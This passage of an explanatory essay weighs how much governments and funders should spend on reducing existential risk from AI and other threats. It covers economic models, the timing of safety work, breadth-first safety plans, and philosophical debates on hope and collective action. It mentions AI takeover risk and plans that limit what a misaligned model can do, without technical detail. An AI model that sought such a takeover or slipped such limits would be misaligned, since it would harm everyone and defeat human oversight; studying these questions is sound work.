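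Jones's case for heavy spending holds if the starting risk is larger. At 10 percent, the tenfold benefit offsets the tenfold cost, and the corrected model again gives 15.8 percent of GDP. At a starting risk of 5 percent, it gives 8.3 percent of GDP. Risks of 5 and 10 percent were the two median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In slides from August 2025, Jones proposes a smaller sum, a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year. On the corrected figures, this is worth spending if the starting risk is at least about 2.4 percent.

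### What the model leaves out

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most proposed safety measures also change how companies build AI. All AI investment in the United States was then about 1 percent of GDP, so spending 15.8 percent of GDP on safety would have been many times the total investment in AI.

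Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also questions the survey estimates because the wording of a question can affect the answers. For comparison, he puts US spending on climate change, a threat with more predictable trends, at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

Jones averages over the unknown values, but a government may prefer to prepare for the worst plausible case. Such caution can lead it to spend more or less. If the government is unsure only about the size of the risk, it will spend more than it would by averaging. If it also thinks safety work might achieve nothing, the worst case is one in which it wastes the money, so it may spend nothing.

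The model also treats spending as a single decision, whereas in reality people learn as they go. If nobody knows whether φ is zero or one half, a government could pay for two years of work, look for progress and then decide whether to fund the other eight. This helps only if progress is visible, which is doubtful for faults that no test can detect.

### A package with a price

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures is worth its cost, rather than what the best total would be. The list includes vaccine prototypes, a network that checks wastewater for new germs, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They estimate that the measures would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

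That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7 percent a year for ten years. The benefit is $646 billion, about 80 percent of which goes to Americans already alive. The package would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Someone can therefore support the package without an opinion about how much of the total risk is removable.

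The 0.1 points are a judgement. The two authors defend the figure as a low bar because the measures would have to prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds like ours. The result is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

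Both this calculation and Jones's use a value of life that agencies derive from small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death can't necessarily pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent chance. The method is therefore more reliable for cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points than by 10.

### The option of not building it

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, let a planner for all humanity refuse. Without AI that can do all human work, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With it, consumption grows by perhaps 30 percent a year, but there is a chance p that the AI kills everyone immediately. The planner should build it only if

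$$p \le 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_A}$$

where W₀ is total welfare without the AI, W_A is total welfare with a safe one, and both give less weight to later years.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, the exponent from the growth models that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the planner discounts welfare by 3 percent a year, it is 45 percent when γ is 1, 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent when γ is 2. When γ is above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a finite amount to welfare, so it can't make up for much risk.

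The only benefit in this comparison is faster growth. In earlier work, Jones found that people with a γ of 3 would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction if AI also halved ordinary death rates, because they face death from disease anyway.

In terms of Jones's formula, refusing to build the AI makes all of its risk removable, but it also means giving up the AI's benefits. The value of φ therefore depends partly on which measures people are willing to consider.

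If nobody can stop the AI, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, even with a γ of 1. If consumption really grows by 30 percent a year, this would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. But the figure applies only to removing the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, which may well be true, but they don't estimate how much risk another dollar of research would remove.

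### Why the removable part matters most

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend depends on φ and δ₀ only through their product, the removable risk. Halving the total risk has the same effect on the budget as halving the share that people can remove.

Suppose threat A carries a 20 percent risk, of which 1 percentage point can be removed, and threat B carries a 3 percent risk, of which 2 points can be removed. Each $10 billion spent on a threat halves its remaining removable risk. The first $10 billion should go to B, where it removes 1 point, compared with half a point for A, even though A is almost seven times as dangerous. Each threat then has 1 removable point left, so the next $10 billion would remove half a point from either.

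Irreducible risk lowers the value of removing other risks. If it is 20 percent and independent of the others, removing a separate risk of 1 percent lowers the total by only 0.8 percentage points. At 90 percent, it lowers the total by 0.1 points. The value of all safety work falls in the same proportion, which is a reason to spend less overall but not to change how the money is divided.

### Research, time, prevention and survival

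The same rule applies to kinds of work, except that some, such as research and delay, are worth more in combination. Suppose a threat has a summed hazard of 1 without safety work, which is a risk of 63 percent. If the present researchers can halve this hazard before the deadline, the risk falls to 39 percent. Doubling either the staff or the time would lower it to 22 percent, and doubling both would lower it to 6 percent, provided that waiting is safe and the new researchers are as good as the old. A donor therefore can't rank research against delay without knowing how much of each there will be.

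Most of the money against mirror bacteria should go to prevention, while money against a very large eruption can only help people survive it.

Stored food could keep billions of people alive after an eruption, but a refuge designed to rebuild civilisation would save few people living today. If the refuge holds 10,000 people and there is a 1 percent chance that they will need it, it saves 100 lives in expectation, worth $700 million at $7 million each. A government that counted only those lives should spend no more than that on the refuge, even if it were certain to work.

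Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should build such refuges as far as citizens are willing to pay for humanity's distant future. They reject a policy of imposing any cost on the present, however large, for a tiny cut in existential risk, such as paying researchers large salaries to stay away from very slightly dangerous technologies. Voters would soon end such a policy. They also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

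That claim is weakest if removing most of the removable risk would take something expensive, such as a ten-year slowdown of AI. But a slowdown that cut the risk by tens of percentage points could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test too, so the dispute would be mainly about how much it would reduce the risk.

### Preparing for early or late deadlines

Money also has to be divided between dangers that might come soon and dangers that might come later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. If returns are logarithmic, the value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is

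$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

where S stands for soon and L for later, p is the chance of that scenario, n is how useful today's work would be in it, and r is all the work people will have done on it by the deadline.

A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated these ratios, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work on the early case was still about three times as valuable because so few people would have time to do any.

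The result changes if today's work also attracts future researchers, so that 1 percent more work now means 1 percent more at every later date. The comparison then depends on the work done so far, and late-scenario work comes out about one and a half times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so widely that the first comparison could give a ratio anywhere from 0.12 to about 150.

Expectations about AI have changed since 2015. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as later, but keeps the other medians, would get ratios of 15 and 3, which both favour early scenarios.

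People can still take this too far. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. In its two sets of estimates, a future without an AI takeover is 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize power. Work aimed at the 2027 case therefore has to lower the takeover risk by 30 to 50 percent more to do as much good as work aimed at 2035. According to the note, experienced researchers and policy staff who can start at once could plausibly achieve this.

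Funders may do better to plan for dates nearer 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and with more time they could train people, start organisations and perhaps hire AI workers. State risk also builds up during the longer wait. The note describes many of its inputs as guesses, so its advice that different people should prepare for different dates is more useful than its percentages.

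### Plans with several routes to success

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens argues that companies rely too much on plans in which every step has to work. He counts eight conditions that Google's 2025 safety plan depends on, including that testers can recognise dangerous abilities and that an AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43 percent.

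Dickens would prefer a set of measures that can each succeed when the others fail. If three independent measures each have a 50 percent chance of working, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one works. He recognises that Google's plan already has some of this breadth, since it includes limits on what a misaligned model can do, and he wants companies to publish what they would do if a step failed. A reader suggests adding cheap measures that can't interfere with other work, such as paying for stories about well-behaved AI in the hope that models will learn from them.

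Several routes can fail together, just as layers of defence can. If there is a 30 percent chance that an obstacle blocks every route, adding more cannot raise the chance of success above 70 percent. A shared obstacle therefore has the same effect as the irreducible part of Jones's risk, and money for another route would be better spent on finding a way around the obstacle.

Splitting a budget can also leave every project too small. Suppose one plan has a 60 percent chance of success with all the money. Dividing the money equally among three independent plans gives a better chance of at least one success only if each plan has more than about a 26 percent chance. Early research can often meet that standard because trying an idea is cheap. A treaty inspection system might not, since inspectors who can check only a third of the data centres may not persuade either government to sign.

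### Preparing for little political will

Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into his Plans C and D, where safety depends on one company's lead or on a small team inside a company, because most of the total risk comes from worlds where nobody carries out a stronger plan. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that political will is low, and that the takeover risk in that case is 50 percent. Cutting that risk from 50 to 45 percent would lower the total risk by 3 percentage points.

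Safety methods for a company with little interest in them have to work with few staff and little compute. *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical company where ten concerned employees have about 3 percent of the compute. Their colleagues would soon drop any safeguard that made their own work harder, so the team would need methods whose complicated parts it could run itself. Researchers elsewhere could develop and test these methods in advance, and a more careful company could use them too.

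A commenter named Rohin objects that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder, and expects the team would get closer to 0.3 percent of the compute. Others add that the company might hide its riskiest projects from the team or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. If the team could remove only a hundredth of the risk, the gain in the example would shrink from 3 percentage points to 0.3.

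Raising political will could then achieve more. Total risk would fall by about 2 points if 5 percentage points of probability shifted from the careless world to one that tries very hard, where Greenblatt puts the risk at 7 percent. This assumes the two worlds differ only in how hard people try. Political will can also rise suddenly after a frightening incident, and governments would have little time to write a workable inspection plan if nobody had prepared one.

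## How should people act when they expect the best effort to fail?

Some people who work on existential risk do not expect any plan to succeed. In a post on 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not solved alignment, that nobody else was close, and that AI would very probably kill everyone. He therefore suggested helping humanity to "die with slightly more dignity". Some readers hoped, because of the date, that he was joking. But Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, writes in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had heard Yudkowsky say almost all of it on other occasions.

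Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, not by calm acceptance, so anything that makes survival more likely adds dignity and giving up adds none.

### A score for very poor odds

The log-odds L are the logarithm of the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 50 percent chance has log-odds of zero, and a 1 percent chance has log-odds of about −4.6. A small gain ΔL changes the probability by roughly

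$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p) \times \Delta L$$

The same gain in log-odds therefore raises the chance of survival most when that chance is near 50 percent.

| Chance of survival now | Effect of adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Effect of doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |

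Doubling the odds always adds about 0.69 to L, which Yudkowsky counts as one bit of dignity.

Yudkowsky's main reason for measuring progress in log-odds of survival is psychological. Someone who thinks survival has almost no chance will still think so after a year of excellent work. They may then stop trying, or persuade themselves that a favourite scheme is sure to succeed. In log-odds, the year's work is real progress, so they have a goal they can reach without deceiving themselves about the likely outcome. Yudkowsky also hopes that if he is wrong about something important, people who have kept working will be better placed to use the opportunity.

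The scale also makes sense when gains multiply. If ten projects each double the odds, together they raise the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth almost 17, but only because of the order in which we count them. Removing any one of the ten would lower the final chance by almost 17 points.

But Yudkowsky doesn't use log-odds to decide how hard to work. He writes that he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent, and now tries a little less hard. This makes sense if he cares about probability, because a given gain in log-odds raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much when that chance starts at 50 percent as when it starts at 1 percent.

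### When log-odds and probability disagree

Humanity will either survive or not, so people ultimately want to raise the probability of survival. If they know the current probability, the project that adds most to the log-odds also adds most to the probability. But if they are unsure how bad the odds are, the two measures can rank projects differently.

Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 percent, because alignment is extremely hard, or 30 percent, because it is only moderately hard. Project A would add 1 to the log-odds of survival, but only in the extremely hard case. Project B would add 0.2, but only in the moderately hard case. On average, A adds five times as much to the log-odds as B (0.5 compared with 0.1), but it raises the overall chance of survival by only about 0.09 percentage points, while B raises it by 2.2.

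A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that maximising expected log-odds can also lead people to avoid useful information. If the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 percent, it is 0.55 percent overall, which corresponds to log-odds of −5.2. Learning which figure is right would change the log-odds to either −6.9 or −4.6, an average of about −5.75. The expected log-odds fall even though survival is no less likely, so someone who cared only about maximising them would prefer not to find out.

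A defender of the score replied with a gambling example. A bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling your money and a 49 percent chance of losing it is profitable on average, but a gambler who stakes everything ten times has only about one chance in 800 of avoiding bankruptcy. If more good bets are coming, it is better to stake a small fraction each time. Similarly, people who face very poor odds but expect many more chances to improve them should build up gains rather than risk everything on one attempt. Their long-run goal is still to raise the probability of success. This is a good defence of using log-odds to guide a long campaign, but it doesn't help with a final decision or with a choice between projects like A and B that matter in different circumstances.

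Both measures also require an estimate of how much a project helps. The forum essay *Playing in the dark* warns that AI researchers could rely on test scores the way American planners in the Vietnam War relied on casualty statistics and kill ratios, which improved while they lost the war. A commenter on Ladish's post defends dignity as a rough substitute for an estimate, because people may be able to see that one plan is saner and more careful than another even if both seem to leave no chance of survival. It is uncertain whether saner and more careful plans work better.

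Other critics think Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic. In *Success without dignity*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky argues that the world might avoid an AI takeover partly by luck.

### Looking for a way to win

Ladish accepts, for the sake of argument, that the odds are terrible and that people should maximise log-odds. He objects to Yudkowsky's phrase because it reminds him of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He prefers a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind usually loses by playing for small gains. A good player instead works out which cards, known as "outs", could still win the game and prepares to use them if they come up.

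For AI risk, this may mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as a new alignment method or a policy that gains time. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and Ladish thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. He reports that a leading alignment researcher became less motivated after constantly hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail. But he is unsure how many others would find his own approach more motivating.

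The main objection in the comments is that a Magic player can often work out all the outs, but nobody knows all of humanity's. Suppose someone believes that the only hope is a drastic plan that works under one unlikely condition. The condition has a 2 percent chance of being true, and if it is, the plan would raise the chance of survival from zero to 50 percent, an overall gain of 1 percentage point. But if the condition is false, humanity may have a 5 percent chance of surviving by some route this person hasn't thought of. If the plan reduces that chance to 3.75 percent, the overall loss is about 1.2 points, so the plan does more harm than good.

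Commenters add that it is much easier to find a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, and that a hundred people pursuing different ways to succeed could get in each other's way. Ladish replies that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He and Yudkowsky reject violent schemes as very unlikely to work. Yudkowsky also warns against lying about the odds, because people who have deceived each other will find it harder to cooperate if an opportunity comes.

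One commenter suggests treating the problem like a faulty program. A programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are can still tidy up the code. Better computer security and more reliable ways to test AI could likewise help in many situations, including some nobody has foreseen.

### Acting as if effort matters

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues that trying hard to save humanity can have an enormous expected value even if it will probably fail. For instance, raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to 1.1 percent would save, in expectation, eight million of the eight billion people alive today.

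People who expect to fail are often told to act as if the outcome depends on their effort. Expected value supports this advice for choosing between projects that differ only in how much they reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, a 20 percent chance that it is safe anyway, and a 10 percent chance that the outcome depends on effort. In that last case, project A raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points and project B by 3. Someone choosing between them can ignore the first two cases, because neither project changes the outcome in them. Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning when he concentrated on the worlds in his growth model where humanity can survive.

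But the 10 percent still matters when people decide how much to sacrifice. A raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.5 points. If a government thinks A's sacrifices are worth making only for a gain of at least 1 point, it should reject A. Officials who assumed that effort matters would credit A with the full 5 points and approve it.

Assuming the favourable case also damages planning if it leads people to ignore a bad case where they could still do something. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives in five years and a 30 percent chance that it arrives in twenty. A ten-year research programme would raise the chance of survival by 10 points if there were time to finish it. An emergency plan would raise it by 4 points in either case. The emergency plan is better, because it is worth 4 points on average and the research only 3. A researcher who assumes that AI will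 take twenty years, because five would be hopeless, chooses the research and gives up those 4 points in the more likely case. If the emergency plan achieved nothing within five years, it would be worth only 1.2 points on average, and the researcher would be right to ignore the early case.

Yudkowsky warns that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They tell themselves that alignment must be easy because they are doomed otherwise, and later use the same reasoning to assume that governments will cooperate and companies will slow down. If five independent assumptions each have a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.03 percent. A plan that depends on all five is useless in nearly every world, including many where a different plan could have worked. He thinks that in the worlds where humanity survives, people keep planning for the situation they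 expect and are ready when something turns out better.

### Professor Procrastinate

People can also expect a plan to fail because they won't do their own part. A student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes them, the student will get an excellent job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a worse job. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no job. She could write them, but she won't. Should she agree?

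Holly Smith published the original case in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Possibilists think the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists think she ought to decline, because the student would in fact be better off if she did.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it may bring about the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, but also a conditional duty to decline if she won't write them. Critics of actualism object that it lets people escape duties by having bad characters, since a reliable professor would have a duty to help.

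*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) defends a form of actualism that avoids part of this objection. On this view, the professor ought to decline if the question is only whether to agree, but she ought to agree and write the comments if the question is about the whole course of action. She can't do both, but she can still avoid failing in any duty. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the comments if she agreed, so if she did agree and write them, she would have had no duty to decline.

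This answer depends on a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) considers a professor who is very unlikely to write the comments but still might. Her reason for declining remains even if she does write them. The paper concludes that she ought to decline, although it would be better if she agreed and wrote the comments.

Suppose helpful comments are worth 10, declining is worth 6 and a broken promise is worth nothing. If q is the chance that she will write the comments if she agrees, agreeing is worth 10q, so she should agree only if q is above 60 percent. She could also try to raise q, for example by asking a colleague to check on her.

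In *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, Timmerman (2019) applies the dispute to people who want to do as much good as possible. He finds both views implausible and argues for combining them.

### When other people won't do their part

The success of most plans against an existential risk also depends on what other people do. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) describes two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die without an operation. Slice must cut and Patch must stitch the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did.

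Dr. Slice shouldn't cut the patient if nobody will stitch the wound, and Dr. Patch can't stitch a wound that doesn't exist. Yet many people feel the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund concludes that morality can require a combination of acts from several people even when none of them has a duty to act alone.

He also argues that people are sometimes able to do things they will never do. A man who is too selfish to take out his rubbish is still able to do it. If this is right, a treaty can still be part of humanity's best effort even if governments will probably refuse to sign it.

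Estlund argues that understanding justice is valuable even when it has no practical use. This is his reply to the possible objection that such a demanding standard is useless if people can't use it to decide what to do now. For existential risk, the standard does have a practical use, because people can use it to see how much they could gain by persuading others. Slice, for example, could telephone Patch and try to persuade him before leaving for the golf course.

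If others won't cooperate, whether someone should do their part depends on what it achieves alone. In Gan's model of competing labs, the risk falls even if only one lab slows down. A method of inspecting data centres can remain useful even if the first negotiations fail. But building Plan A's data centres with no reliable way to destroy them would be worse than not building them.

### Does one contribution make a difference?

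*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes a problem in which enough people acting together could prevent serious harm, yet no single person's act seems to make a difference.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that an individual's action usually has some chance of triggering a large effect. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) illustrates his argument with buying chickens. Suppose a shop orders another 25 chickens each time it sells 25. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order, so the expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken.

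Mark Budolfson criticises this kind of reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. The real chance can be much smaller than you would infer from the average, because supply chains have buffers. A shop may absorb small changes in sales by throwing away a little more or less food. A customer who knows this could be almost certain that one purchase won't change the next order. Similarly, if a minister would act only after receiving 100,000 letters and always gets about 300, one more letter has practically no chance of making the minister act.

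*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that when one person's effort is useless, the group's may be too. If 300 letters can't change a minister's mind, all 300 writers should do something else, so what is best for each person doesn't conflict with what is best for the group. This is right about the 300, but it doesn't settle what people should do if 100,000 care about the issue and most stay silent because they expect the others to. Each of them could probably do more good by helping to organise the rest than by writing a letter.

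Research can be useful without reaching a threshold, and it may become much more valuable if other projects succeed. In the example of ten projects that each double the odds, one project adds only 0.1 percentage points if it is the only one to succeed, but almost 17 if the other nine succeed too. If there is a 5 percent chance that all nine succeed and a 95 percent chance that none does, the project adds about 0.9 points in expectation, mostly from the unlikely case in which all nine succeed.

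### Is hope rational when the odds are poor?

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* separates the questions of what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel. Philosophers disagree about how far hope should influence what people believe and do.

Two people can both want humanity to survive and give it a 5 percent chance, yet one may feel hopeful while the other despairs. Something besides the desire and the probability must explain the difference. So hope is not fully explained by a common account, on which people hope for something if they want it and think it is possible but not certain.

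The philosopher Philip Pettit compares hope to precaution. A cautious person may prepare as if a disaster were going to happen, even if it probably won't. A hopeful person acts as if a good outcome were likely, and so doesn't lose heart each time the evidence gets worse. This may help someone finish a long project, but it can also lead to bad plans. A government that acted as if alignment would succeed would see little reason to prepare a way to stop AI development.

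Adrienne Martin's account of hope avoids this problem. On her account, a hopeful person estimates the chance of an outcome from the evidence, then decides that the chance is high enough to justify giving the outcome a place in their thoughts, feelings and plans. That decision can reasonably depend on how much is at stake and on how hope affects the person's life. Someone can therefore be hopeful about a 1 percent chance of survival and still use the 1 percent estimate when choosing between projects.

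Believing in success can make it more likely. William James gave the example of a mountaineer who has to leap across a gap and is more likely to manage it if he believes he can. Confidence won't make an alignment method work on a superintelligence, but it may affect how many people try to develop such methods and how long governments keep negotiating. This is a good reason to tell people their work could help. It doesn't justify telling them success is likely when it isn't, because they might then neglect other defences.

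Ladish finds that hope helps him work and thinks people can keep it while being honest about the odds. A commenter on his post worries that looking for a more encouraging phrase could be a way to avoid accepting how bad the odds are. If survival depends on using an unexpected opportunity shortly before superintelligence arrives, people who have already faced the likelihood of failure may be calmer and more ready to act than those facing it for the first time.
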